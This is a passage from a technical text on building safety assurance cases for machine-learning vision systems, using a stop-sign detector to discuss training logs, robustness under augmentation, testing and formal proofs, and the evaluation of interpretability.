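The last item matters because choosing the best seed is also a search. A team that tries 60 settings with five seeds each has chosen from 300 models and should report that number.

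The spread between seeds doesn't change a test result for the finished detector, but it matters when the team retrains the model, because the new version may differ from the old one as much as the models trained with seeds 2 and 3 differ from each other.

### A useful log entry and a useless one

Picardi and colleagues observe that programmers routinely keep a history of their code, but that most machine learning projects have no similar record. A development log stops a team from repeating failed experiments and helps new members learn from them.

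Below are two invented entries for the same change.

| | Useful entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Run 40 scored 0.97 on training images and 0.88 on validation images. The gap was widest for partly hidden signs. | Overfitting |
| Change | Dropout of 0.2 in the last two layers. Code, data and other settings as in run 40. | Added dropout and tidied up some settings |
| Reason | More images of hidden signs will take six weeks. A smaller network (run 38) missed distant signs. | Standard practice |
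| Test set in advance | Keep the change if mean validation score rises by 0.01 or more over five seeds. | None |
| Effect | Validation 0.91 (standard deviation 0.006), up from 0.88 (0.007). Training 0.94. | Much better |
| Side effects | Recall beyond 60 metres fell from 0.90 to 0.89. | None recorded |
| Decision | Keep. Recheck distant signs after the next data delivery. | Keep |

The useful entry lets a reviewer repeat the experiment and challenge the decision, for example by arguing that the loss of distant signs matters more than the gain on hidden ones. The useless entry may describe the same work, but nobody can tell from it whether the dropout or the tidying improved the results, or whether they improved at all.

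The entry needs both the training and the validation score because dropout can narrow the gap between them just by making the model worse on the training images. If the scores had gone from 0.97 and 0.88 to 0.90 and 0.88, the overfitting would seem to be fixed, but the detector would be no better on new signs.

Changes can also interfere with one another. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign detector example, the developers use several training techniques, including a scheduler that varies the learning rate, and log the improvement from each. If a combination is new, the developers must show that the techniques still work together. In a hypothetical case, the validation score is 0.88 without dropout or the scheduler, 0.91 with dropout alone, 0.90 with the scheduler alone and 0.90 with both. Each technique helps alone, but a log that contained only those two gains would support the false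 conclusion that using both is better than using dropout alone.

Software can record settings, scores and times, which makes it harder to leave out failed runs. It can't record why the developers chose those settings, so they have to write down their reasons, preferably before they see the result. If all the reasons in a log date from the week before the safety review, the reviewer should treat them as reconstructed after the fact.

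### What an author can claim from the record

A good record supports a claim such as "The developers compared 60 settings, drawn at random from stated ranges, by a rule they fixed in advance, and the selected setting had the best mean validation score over five seeds." A reviewer can check every part of this claim. It also fits the AMLAS claim that the model parameters are appropriate, if the author also explains why the ranges and the rule suited the safety requirements. This explanation is needed because an orderly search that rewards overall accuracy can still choose a detector that performs poorly in fog.

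The record doesn't show that the chosen detector performs well enough, because all 60 settings may be inadequate and the search only picks the best of them. Evidence from regularisation and early stopping has the same limit. The log can show that they narrowed the gap between training and validation scores, but not how the detector performs on British roads in heavy rain if neither set includes such images.

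A claim that training is repeatable is worth testing. Ashmore and colleagues warn that reproducing the training of a complex model is rarely straightforward and requires careful version control, which teams often neglect. To test this, someone outside the development team can retrain the detector from the log alone. The new model may not be identical, because some hardware gives slightly different results each time, but its scores should fall within the spread the developers reported across seeds. If they don't, something that affected the result is missing from the log.

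The record also goes out of date. Ashmore and colleagues point out that a tuning strategy that works well now may not remain the best as the model and its data change. If the team adds 20,000 British images to the training data and keeps the old learning rate and dropout, the log of the original search is evidence about a different training problem. The developers should rerun at least part of the search, include the old setting among the trials, and record whether it still performs best.

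## Arguing robustness from data augmentation, tests and proofs

A claim that the stop-sign detector is robust has to name what it is robust to. Ashmore and colleagues start from the *input domain*, which is everything the model can accept. For a greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 brightness levels, that is 256⁶⁵⁵³⁶ images, a number with about 158,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise, but three smaller sets matter for safety:

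- The *operational domain* contains the inputs that the surroundings can produce, such as a picture taken with a fly on the lens.
- The *failure domain* contains the inputs that a fault elsewhere in the system can produce, such as a picture taken through a cracked lens.
- The *adversarial domain* contains the inputs that an attacker can produce, such as a picture with small changes chosen to fool the model.

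All the conditions in the stop-sign robustness requirement (rain, fog, glare, light, hidden signs and damaged signs) belong to the operational domain. Evidence that the model meets the requirement therefore covers only one of the three sets, while an unqualified claim that the model is "sufficiently robust" covers all three.

To cover the failure domain, engineers use the system's design to work out how each failed part would change the image. If the vehicle discards images from a camera that fails its built-in test, the safety case needs evidence about that test instead of the model. For the adversarial domain, testers can try known attacks and feed the model malformed data, but they can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of.

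### Counting the conditions

The stop-sign requirement has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, occlusion and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Testing 59 signs in each combination without a miss would require 101,952 signs in total.

Even a detector that finds 99% of signs in every combination would fail this test, because about 770 of the combinations would include at least one missed sign. To have a 90% chance of passing in every combination, a detector could miss only about one sign in a million.

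The team can remove combinations that don't occur. If experts agree that thick fog blocks low-sun glare, 324 combinations disappear, but 1,404 remain.

*Pairwise testing* reduces the number much further. The team chooses combinations so that every level of each feature appears at least once with every level of every other feature. The six features have 183 such pairs. Each test sets all six features, so it covers 15 pairs. Rain and fog alone have 16 pairs, so the team needs at least 16 tests, and a careful choice of 17 covers all 183 pairs. With 59 signs per test, the team needs 1,003 signs, about 1% of the full number.

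The smaller test set misses many combinations of three or more conditions. In the example by Paterson and colleagues, the assurance team worries about signs that are partly hidden, in fog and in low light. Those three features have 36 combinations of levels, and 17 tests can include at most 17 of them. All six features together have 847 combinations of three levels, and 17 tests can include at most 340. Covering all 847 would take at least 64 tests, or 3,776 signs. A sensible compromise is to test all the pairs and add the combinations of three that most concern experts.

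After a pairwise test, the author can claim the required recall in the 17 combinations tested. To extend the claim to the other 1,711, the author must assume that no serious weakness appears only when three or more conditions occur together, which the safety case should state. Ashmore and colleagues warned in 2019 that nobody had shown that reaching a particular level of coverage has a practical benefit. A figure such as "100% of pairs" therefore describes how much the team tested but doesn't measure the detector's robustness.

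### Adding altered images to the training data

Developers cannot produce heavy rain, thick fog and a damaged sign on demand, so they alter the pictures they have. Each altered copy keeps its original label, so training penalises the model if the alteration changes its answer.

| Kind of augmentation | What the developers do | Why it may help | What can go wrong with road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
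| Geometric | Shift, rotate, resize or crop the picture | The model sees signs in more positions and at more angles | A mirror image makes "turn left" look like "turn right", so the label is wrong |
| Photometric | Change the brightness, contrast or colour | The model depends less on one kind of light | A large colour shift can make a red sign look blue |
| Synthetic | Draw rain, fog or scratches, or generate whole pictures | The model sees conditions that are rare or dangerous to film | The model learns quirks of the drawing program |
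| Adversarial | Search for small changes that fool the model, then train on them with the correct label | The model loses weaknesses that an attacker could use | Accuracy on ordinary pictures can fall |

Erasing random parts of a picture can help the model detect partly hidden signs, because it can't depend on any one part. Under the data requirements in the stop-sign example, a bounding box must contain the whole sign even if something hides part of it, so a developer who pastes a branch over half a sign must not shrink the box. If the developer shifts the picture, the box must move with it.

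The stop-sign developers also use *mix-up*, which blends two pictures and their labels. A blend of 70% stop sign and 30% speed limit sign gets a label in the same proportions. A camera would never take such a picture, but training on these blends makes the model change its answer gradually between classes.

To decide which pictures to add, developers can sort the model's errors by the features of the pictures. Ashmore and colleagues describe a method that produces a table of failures, from which a person might conclude that a model misses white cars driving away on forest roads. The developers then add more pictures of that kind, and the testers need other pictures of the same kind to check whether the model has improved.

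The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a sample assurance case in *Annexe 5* of its guidance. The claim is that a system is sufficiently robust. The argument is that the developers trained it on adversarial examples and other altered data meant to represent harsh conditions, and the evidence is a record that they did so. This record is evidence of how the system was trained, but it doesn't show that the system is sufficiently robust.

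### The scratched lens

Picardi and colleagues' scratched-lens example is better to follow because it includes a physical test. The developers train the classifier on synthetic scratches, but it must reach 98% accuracy on pictures taken through real lenses with scratches of up to 1 mm.

Before the team handles any lenses, the requirement has to specify the size, position and number of scratches allowed. A scratch 1 mm long is much less serious than one 1 mm wide, and a scratch in the centre may matter more than one at the edge. Someone also has to inspect the lenses in service, because the claim no longer applies once a scratch exceeds the limit.

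The testers should photograph the same signs through clean and scratched lenses, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the scratches. Claiming 98% accuracy with 95% confidence takes 149 independent images without an error. Images taken through the same lens share the same scratch, so they aren't fully independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for effective sample size gives:

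- 10 lenses with 60 images each: 600 ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.1) = 87
- 60 lenses with 10 images each: 600 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 316

Both plans produce 600 images, but only the second provides enough information. Scratching more lenses is worth more than taking more pictures.

These invented results show why the physical scratches matter:

| Test images | Accuracy, trained without scratches | Accuracy, trained with synthetic scratches |
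|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Synthetic scratches | 90.0% | 98.7% |
| Physical scratches | 91.0% | 96.0% |

Augmentation raised accuracy with real scratches from 91% to 96%, but the model still fails the requirement. Testers who used only synthetic scratches would have passed the model.

A robustness test must not reuse the program that altered the training images, even with new pictures and new random numbers. For example, the program might draw a scratch as a thin, sharp line, but a real scratch is too close to the camera to be in focus, so it scatters light, lowers the contrast and causes streaks around bright lamps. Training on the program's images teaches the model to ignore thin lines, and testing on more such images only confirms that it has learned to do so.

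The same problem can arise between two separate teams. Paterson and colleagues allow the assurance team to alter existing images when it can't find real ones of a difficult combination. If both teams use the same program to add rain, the verification data are not independent of the training data in how they show rain. The assurance team should use a different program and check it against reality where possible, for instance by filming 100 signs both dry and in heavy rain. If the detector misses 12% of the signs in real rain but only 3% when synthetic rain is added to the dry pictures, the synthetic rain is too easy a test.

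Altered images are still useful for finding faults. Ashmore and colleagues describe DeepTest, a tool for testing driving models that adds fog or lens distortion to a picture and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Nobody has to label the altered pictures, because the right answer shouldn't change. The team can use a failure to decide where to look for faults, but a pass is only as convincing as the simulated fog or distortion is realistic.

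### Gains that don't carry over

Experiments on image classifiers have measured how far the benefits of augmentation extend. The main experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used networks that are now old, so a team should treat the results as a warning and measure the size of the effect on its own detector.

ImageNet-C, a standard test, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and synthetic weather, to ordinary photographs. Researchers are supposed to leave these corruptions out of their training data. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suspected that this precaution was too weak, because a different alteration can look much the same as a corruption in the test. In a small trial, they trained models on overlapping, shifted copies of pictures. The models became better at recognising pictures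 with motion blur, which was not in their training data.

They then measured similarity. For each alteration, they recorded the average change it caused in the internal features of a trained network. The distance from a training scheme to a corruption was

distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where f is that average change and c is the corruption. They took the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples to learn from. Across 512 training schemes, a shorter distance went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

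The main experiment used ten new corruptions. Thirty were written, and the ten least like those in ImageNet-C were chosen. Their strength was set so that a model with ordinary training performed about equally well on the new corruptions and on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
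| AugMix (blends of several simple alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C. On the dissimilar corruptions, AugMix, which uses a broader mixture of alterations, still cuts the error by 5.3 percentage points, but Patch Gaussian cuts it by only 1.1. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation and found no consistent rise in error, so the new test doesn't seem to be harder in general.

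The requirement for the stop-sign detector names rain and fog, so the developers are free to train on them, but their synthetic rain may not resemble real rain. Mud on a sign isn't on the list, and the result suggests that training on rain may do little for it. A team can estimate the risk by leaving one alteration, such as synthetic snow, out of training and testing on it. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some alterations for testing, as is done with images.

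The similarity measure can't replace a fog test, though, because fog was one of the exceptions where similarity to the AutoAugment scheme did not predict the error.

### Harm to particular classes

Augmentation can also raise average accuracy while making the model worse at recognising some classes of object. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found that the settings with the best average result could sharply reduce accuracy on individual classes.

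The most worrying case that Balestriero and colleagues report involves transfer learning. They trained a network on ImageNet, then used it on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Adding random cropping to the ImageNet training reduced accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%. The stop-sign detector starts from a network trained for a truck, so augmentation that another company did years earlier might have made it worse at some signs. The developers can't see this in their own development log, so they have to test each class of sign and, if possible, get the truck network's training records.

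Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, that part of the harm came from the labels. They repeated the ImageNet experiment with crops as small as 8% of the picture. Under the original labels, 83 of the 1,000 classes ended up more than four percentage points below their best result. Under more complete labels, which accept any object in the picture, the number fell to 37. Accuracy on barn spiders dropped from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the more complete labels the strongest cropping gave that class its best result.

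Kirichenko and colleagues trace the errors in the remaining classes to the augmentation of other classes. For example, if a program crops a picture of a car down to one wheel and keeps the label "car", the model learns to call wheels cars. Balestriero and colleagues had tried turning augmentation off for the classes it harmed, which didn't help. In the example, the developers would have to change how they crop cars. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for classes with a growing number of false positives and adjusted the augmentation of those classes, which improved accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

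Cropping can cause the same mistake with road signs. A 30 mph sign and an 80 km/h sign, both cropped to the final zero, become near-identical pictures with different labels. After any change to the augmentation, the developers should compare the *confusion rate* for each pair of signs, which is the share of signs of one class that the model classifies as the other. They should also do this for mix-up, because *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that combine pictures. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that reduced the effect on five data sets, but a team that uses such a method still needs the results for each class.

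Dozens of traffic signs form hundreds of pairs that a classifier could confuse, and some of these mistakes matter far more than others. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* (2021), propose rating each possible mistake by how similar the two signs are and how severe the consequences would be. The safety case then provides the strongest evidence against the mistakes with the highest ratings. This is a good way to decide which pairs to test properly.

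### Proving that a small change doesn't matter

A test covers only the images that someone tried. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to cover every image in a stated set. The usual property is *local robustness*. For an image x that the model h classifies correctly, it states that

h(x′) = h(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε

The word "correctly" matters, because a model can also be robustly wrong.

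Testing can't establish this property. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and trying only the highest and lowest permitted setting of each would take 2³⁰⁷² pictures. A *solver* instead searches for a counterexample by reasoning about whole groups of pictures:

1. Engineers write the network as a set of equations. Many networks consist of weighted sums followed by the function max(0, z), so each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z.
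2. They add the limits on each pixel.
3. They add the condition that some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.
4. The solver looks for values that satisfy everything. If it finds some, they form a picture that fools the model. If it proves that there are none, the property holds.

Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 50 such units could mean 2⁵⁰ cases. Solvers rule out most of them early, but solving time can still grow very quickly.

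*Bound propagation* is faster and less exact. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could have, layer by layer. Take a toy network with one pixel x between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes 2x, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and another computes x, between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports a stop sign if

first unit − second unit − 0.25 > 0

The bounds give a lowest value of 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the method can't prove that the network always reports the sign. Yet the expression equals x − 0.25, which is never below 0.15. The bounds are too loose because they combine the lowest value of the first unit with the highest of the second, and no single pixel value produces both. Splitting the range in two solves the problem here. The lower bound is 0.05 for x from 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.15 for x from 0.5 to 0.6, so the network reports the sign across the whole range.

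Bound propagation proves robustness if it succeeds. The model may still be robust if it fails, so the author should report that result as "not proved".

Picardi and colleagues' example of a requirement for such a proof is too broad. The requirement is that a small change to any input should not alter the result, which no useful classifier can meet. If a model classifies some pictures as "stop" and others as "no sign", a gradual change from one to the other must cross a point where the result switches, and two almost identical pictures on either side of that point get different results. An author should specify in the requirement which images it covers and how large the change can be.

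A proof also doesn't remove the need for sampling. Suppose the team proves the property for each of 59 independent pictures of signs. It can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the property holds for at least 95% of such pictures. The proof covers every permitted change to those 59 pictures, but any claim about signs the team never photographed is still statistical.

### Why a pixel limit isn't fog

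A limit on each pixel is convenient for mathematicians, but it corresponds to nothing on a road. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, use a simple formula for uniform haze:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

White haze at level 0.6 changes a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit on how much each pixel can change would have to be at least 0.54 to include that picture, which is too large to be useful. Even a limit of 0.5 allows every picture to become the same plain grey, so no model could keep the right answer for both a stop sign and a speed limit sign. Haze changes all the pixels together according to a single number, but a pixel limit lets each one change separately, so nearly all the pictures it allows look nothing like haze.

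DeepCert directly checks a model's robustness to haze, blur or contrast changes. For each picture, it searches for the level at which the model first seems to go wrong. It tries 0.5, then repeatedly halves the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. Because the search tests only individual levels, it could miss a failure at 0.3 if the model is correct again at 0.5. For haze, DeepCert can also give the formula to Marabou, a solver that checks every level up to a limit.

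Results for two small models that classify German speed limit signs show how little the pixel limit reveals about haze:

| Picture | Model | Smallest pixel change that causes an error | Lowest haze level that causes an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 1A | 0.002 | 0.623 |
| No. 4 | 1B | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| No. 114 | 1A | 0.002 | 0.451 |
| No. 114 | 1B | 0.002 | 0.225 |

On picture 4, model 1B tolerates larger pixel changes, but model 1A tolerates more haze. On picture 114, both models tolerate the same pixel change, but model 1A tolerates twice as much haze. A team therefore couldn't use the pixel limits to judge which model handles fog better.

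One of the results could mislead reviewers. Accuracy on 50 km/h signs hardly fell for the two most accurate models as the haze increased, because at full haze every picture is a single solid colour, and both models classified that colour as a 50 km/h sign. Similarly, a stop-sign classifier that labelled every blank picture "stop" would have perfect recall in fog that hid the signs, so a robustness test also needs pictures without stop signs.

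The haze level also has to be translated into weather. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues show an illustrative graph in which the detector falls below its required score at levels above 0.5. They would accept this if normal fog stays below that level. Whether it does depends on the distance to the sign. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which fog removes 95% of the light from a beam. If ε is the share of the sign's light that the fog removes, then

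ε = 1 − 0.05^(distance ÷ visibility)

| Visibility | Haze level for a sign at 80 metres | Haze level at 20 metres | Distance at which the level is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 metres | 0.50 | 0.16 | 81 metres |
| 100 metres | 0.91 | 0.45 | 23 metres |

With a visibility of 100 metres, this detector would meet its requirement only within 23 metres of the sign, but a vehicle travelling at 16 metres a second needs about 43 metres to stop comfortably. A limit of 0.5 therefore covers only light fog at the distance where the vehicle needs the detection. The formula simplifies real fog, which is uneven and reflects headlights, so the team should confirm the result with pictures taken in fog.

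### How large a model a solver can handle

Paterson, Wu and colleagues ran the solver on only the two smallest of their six models, with 30 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The solver's result matched the test's in all 30 cases. But those two models were only 82% and 85% accurate on clean pictures, which is too inaccurate for use in a vehicle. The best two models, at over 98%, were tested but had no proofs.

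A high-definition video frame has 2,025 times as many pixels as one of these pictures. According to the 2025 paper by Paterson and colleagues, formal methods are improving but still can't handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications. A detector is harder still to verify, because the proof has to cover the position of the box as well as the class of the sign.

If a team proves the property for a smaller copy of the network, AMLAS requires an argument that the copy represents the real network well enough. Showing that both were trained on the same data is not sufficient. If the team later compresses the network to fit the vehicle's computer, it has to repeat the proof on the compressed version or justify why the original proof still applies.

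The main robustness evidence for a full-sized stop-sign detector will probably have to come from tests. A proof is more realistic for a small component, such as a classifier that checks a cropped picture of each sign the detector finds.

### Trading accuracy for robustness

Making a model more robust can raise or lower its accuracy in ordinary conditions. Mintun and colleagues note that improving robustness to natural corruptions often slightly reduces error on ordinary data, while defending against adversarial changes tends to increase it. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a result for linear regression in which adding correctly labelled, altered data made predictions on ordinary data worse. Because the effect varies, a team has to measure it for its own model.

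The most accurate model on clean images may not be the best in bad weather. In the DeepCert experiments, the model with the highest clean accuracy, 98.8%, did worse than a model with 98.4% clean accuracy once the haze level rose above about 0.7. The second model was also better when the contrast changed.

A hypothetical choice between two stop-sign detectors shows why deciding can be difficult. Fog affects 2% of signs, and the chosen detector must achieve 95% recall in each condition.

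| | Recall in clear weather | Recall in fog | Signs missed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 80% | 1,380 |
| Detector B | 98% | 96% | 2,040 |

Only detector B meets the requirement for each condition, but it misses 660 more signs per 100,000 than detector A. Detector A misses fewer overall as long as fog affects less than about 6% of signs. The requirement still has a purpose, because good performance in clear weather doesn't protect passengers in fog.

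The team could also use detector A and keep the vehicle off the road in fog, which would leave 980 misses among the remaining 98,000 signs. Or it could use a fog sensor to switch between the detectors, as Paterson, Wu and colleagues suggest for haze. This would reduce total misses to 1,060, but only if the sensor works. The safety case would then need evidence for the sensor and the switch as well as for both detectors.

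A reviewer can't reconstruct this decision from the test report of the winning detector. The safety case should therefore record:

- the scores of the rejected candidates in each condition, with the number of independent signs behind each score
- how often each condition occurs on the vehicle's routes, and where that estimate came from
- the change in ordinary accuracy that came with each gain in robustness, measured over several training runs
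- any class of sign that got worse
- who accepted the loss, and which other part of the system makes up for it

The choice of detector depends on the estimate of how often it is foggy. If the operator moved the vehicles to a coast where fog affects 10% of signs, detector A would miss 2,900 signs per 100,000 and detector B 2,200, so the team would have to choose again.

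## Arguing that the model is interpretable enough

An interpretability requirement has to specify who needs to understand what, when, and for which decision. An explanation that helps a developer may be useless to someone investigating a crash, whereas a recall of 95% in fog means the same thing to everyone who reads the test report. Ward and Habli give two safety reasons for wanting to understand a system: to find out what went wrong after it has caused harm, and to predict and prevent future harm.

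For the stop-sign detector, the answers might look like this:

| Who | Decision | When | What they need to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which images to collect next | During training | What the detector relies on, and why it fails on certain signs |
| Assurance team | Which difficult cases to test | Before release | Where the detector is likely to be weak |
| Incident investigator | Whether the vehicles can stay on the road, and what to repair | After a missed or false sign | Why the detector got this sign wrong |
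| Passenger | None, because the vehicle drives itself | Never | Nothing, as far as safety is concerned |

Because a doctor decides about each patient, Ward and Habli expect that a system that advises doctors may need to explain every result, while an autonomous vehicle may need to give explanations only after an incident.

An investigator needs some information from outside the model. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) stress in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that explanations of a model must be linked to explanations of the decisions people made while developing it. A heatmap may show that the detector ignores signs behind branches, but the investigator needs the development log to find out why the developers trained it on so few of them.

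### Kinds of interpretability

A model is *transparent* if people can understand how it works. Ward and Habli suggest asking whether a person could work out the model's outputs from its inputs in a reasonable time. A small decision tree passes this test, and a network with millions of weights fails it. Other models fall in between. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability, usually counts as transparent. But Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that it becomes hard to interpret when it has more inputs than a person can grasp.

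If a model isn't transparent, developers can apply a separate method after training to produce a *post-hoc* explanation. Explanations can be *global*, covering the whole model, or *local*, covering a single output.

| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | All the rules in a decision tree | The path that one case takes through the tree |
| Post-hoc explanation | A simple model that imitates the complicated one | A *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that mattered most, or a *counterfactual*, an altered input that would have led to a different output |

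A global explanation can support reasoning about situations that haven't occurred yet. A local explanation, such as a saliency map for one stop sign, is evidence about that picture, and a safety case author needs a further argument to extend it to other signs.

Ward and Habli also pass on three warnings about post-hoc explanations. Such explanations don't capture causes, they can change a lot after a small change in the input, and several quite different ones can match the same model equally well. The last is a practical problem in hospitals. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of Australian critical care, looked at how clinicians respond when two methods explain the same prediction differently. Anyone who relies on one method in a safety case should therefore explain why they chose it and report whether a second method agreed.

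### The Ward and Habli pattern

The pattern starts from the claim that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The author has to support it with claims about method, context and format:

- *Right method.* The method provides the type of interpretability that the main claim promises, and it is faithful enough to what the model computes.
- *Right context.* The explanation is for the right audience, who receive it at the right time and in the right setting.
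- *Right format.* The audience can understand the explanation and it is relevant to them.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't help a doctor if only the engineers can open the program that produces it.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a system that DeepMind published in 2018 for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues. A second network turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral, with confidence levels.

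| Part of the pattern | Entry for the retinal system |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The logic of the two-network system is transparent to retinal clinicians |
| Method: type | The system follows the normal clinical process, which is to map the tissues and then diagnose |
| Method: fidelity | The map is a real step in the system's calculation, so nobody has to approximate it afterwards |
| Time | With every diagnosis |
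| Setting | The clinic |
| Audience | Retinal clinicians |
| Format | The system's structure and the tissue map, both familiar from clinical work |

Ward and Habli acknowledge that neither network is interpreted in any way. The map shows clinicians what the second network received, but not how it used it. How much this helps depends on where the error is:

- If the map shows fluid where the scan shows none, a clinician who compares them can find both the error and its source.
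- If the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician can disagree with the diagnosis, but nothing in the map explains it.
- If the first network makes tiny errors that happen to accompany one disease, the second may have learned to use them. The map would look normal to a clinician.

An accurate main claim would be that clinicians can inspect an intermediate result. Even then, the evidence in the example (the map and the system's structure) shows only that clinicians receive something readable, not that they catch more wrong diagnoses. To test that, a team could give clinicians scans that the system is known to have misdiagnosed, include the map with half of the scans, and compare how many errors the clinicians catch with and without it.

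### A requirement for the stop-sign detector

The published stop-sign example has no interpretability requirement, but the incident investigator's work provides a safety reason to add one. An investigator who blames fog for a miss that was really caused by a faded sign will recommend the wrong repair, and the other vehicles will go on missing faded signs. The requirement could read as follows, with invented figures:

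*After a missed or false stop sign, an investigator who has the recorded video and the explanations shall identify the cause correctly in at least 80% of cases, within one hour.*

The evidence would come from a trial:

1. Engineers prepare 50 incidents with known causes. They can create some of them by training copies of the detector with a deliberate fault, such as relying on the pole under the sign.
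2. Investigators who haven't seen the incidents name a cause for each one. If they get no more than 5 of the 50 wrong, the exact method supports a claim of at least 80% with 95% confidence, provided that the results are independent.
3. A second group works from the video alone. If this group gets 35 right and the first group gets 45, the explanations raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8. If both groups get 45 right, the investigators meet the requirement but the explanations contributed nothing.
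4. In some extra incidents, the engineers swap in false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test, in which researchers shuffled the reasons given for an insulin dose in 10 cases without telling the doctors. Investigators who accept false explanations as readily as real ones aren't checking them.

This trial supports the evaluation claim in Picardi and colleagues' example. The author also has to show that an investigator could produce the explanations after a real incident. The investigator would need the recorded frames and the exact version of the detector that was in the vehicle, because developers must regenerate explanations whenever they update a model, as Jia and colleagues point out.

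### Testing fidelity and stability

*Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes one test of fidelity, the insertion curve, in a checklist for methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. Testers start with a blurred picture, restore its pixels in the order of importance given by the explanation, and record the model's confidence as they go. If the explanation is faithful, confidence should rise quickly.

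Here are invented results for the stop-sign detector:

| Share of the picture restored | Explanation's order | Random order | Strongest edges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Area under the curve | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The explanation does much better than a random order but only slightly better than a simple edge finder, which has no access to the detector and does well because a road sign has strong edges. The report should therefore include a comparison with a simple method like this. Half-restored pictures are also unlike anything in the training data, so the detector may respond to them in ways it never would on the road.

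An explanation is *stable* if it changes little when the input changes little. Instability can come from the model rather than the explanation method. Suppose a model outputs the value of the brighter of two pixels, and the values are 0.50 and 0.51. A method that measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel will attribute the output entirely to the second pixel. If the two values trade places, each pixel changes by only 0.01 and the output is still 0.51, but the method now attributes it entirely to the first pixel. The explanation is unstable but correct, because the model did switch pixels.

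*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a test of the explanation method itself. Testers shift the input and adjust the model to cancel the shift. The model's behaviour stays the same, so any change in the explanation comes from the method.

For example, suppose a model computes 2a + b from two pixels, a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. A method that multiplies each pixel by its weight gives contributions of 0.4 and 0.6, so b seems more important. If 0.5 is added to both pixels and 1.5 is subtracted from the model's result, the output is still 1.0, but the contributions are 1.4 and 1.1, so a seems more important. An investigator who used this method could reach opposite conclusions about the same detection, depending on how the software represents brightness.

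For the stop-sign detector, the testers could also compare explanations for consecutive video frames in which the detector gives the same result. If the highlighted area jumps from the sign to a tree and back, they should find out whether the detector or the explanation method is responsible before anyone relies on the explanation for a single frame.

### Randomising the weights

Some saliency methods produce convincing maps regardless of what the model has learned. To detect this, testers replace some or all of the model's weights with random numbers and run the method again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

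*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that a method called SplitLRP did badly in this test. The researchers randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and compared the saliency maps before and after. The rank correlation between the two sets was about 1.00. The maps may still reflect what the earlier layers learned, since those layers kept their trained weights, but they carry almost no information about the last three.

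*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a better result for a method that marks the parts of a picture sufficient to preserve the model's output. The researchers compared the areas marked for a trained model with those marked for a fully randomised one on 100 ImageNet pictures. The average correlation was 0.278 and the average intersection over union was 0.042, so the method marked almost entirely different areas for the two models.

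The result of a randomisation test can depend on how the testers measure similarity. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their correlation is −0.5 and a different patch has the highest value in each. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps built into a medical image classifier had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after randomisation, which on its own looks like a clear failure. However, the most important 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

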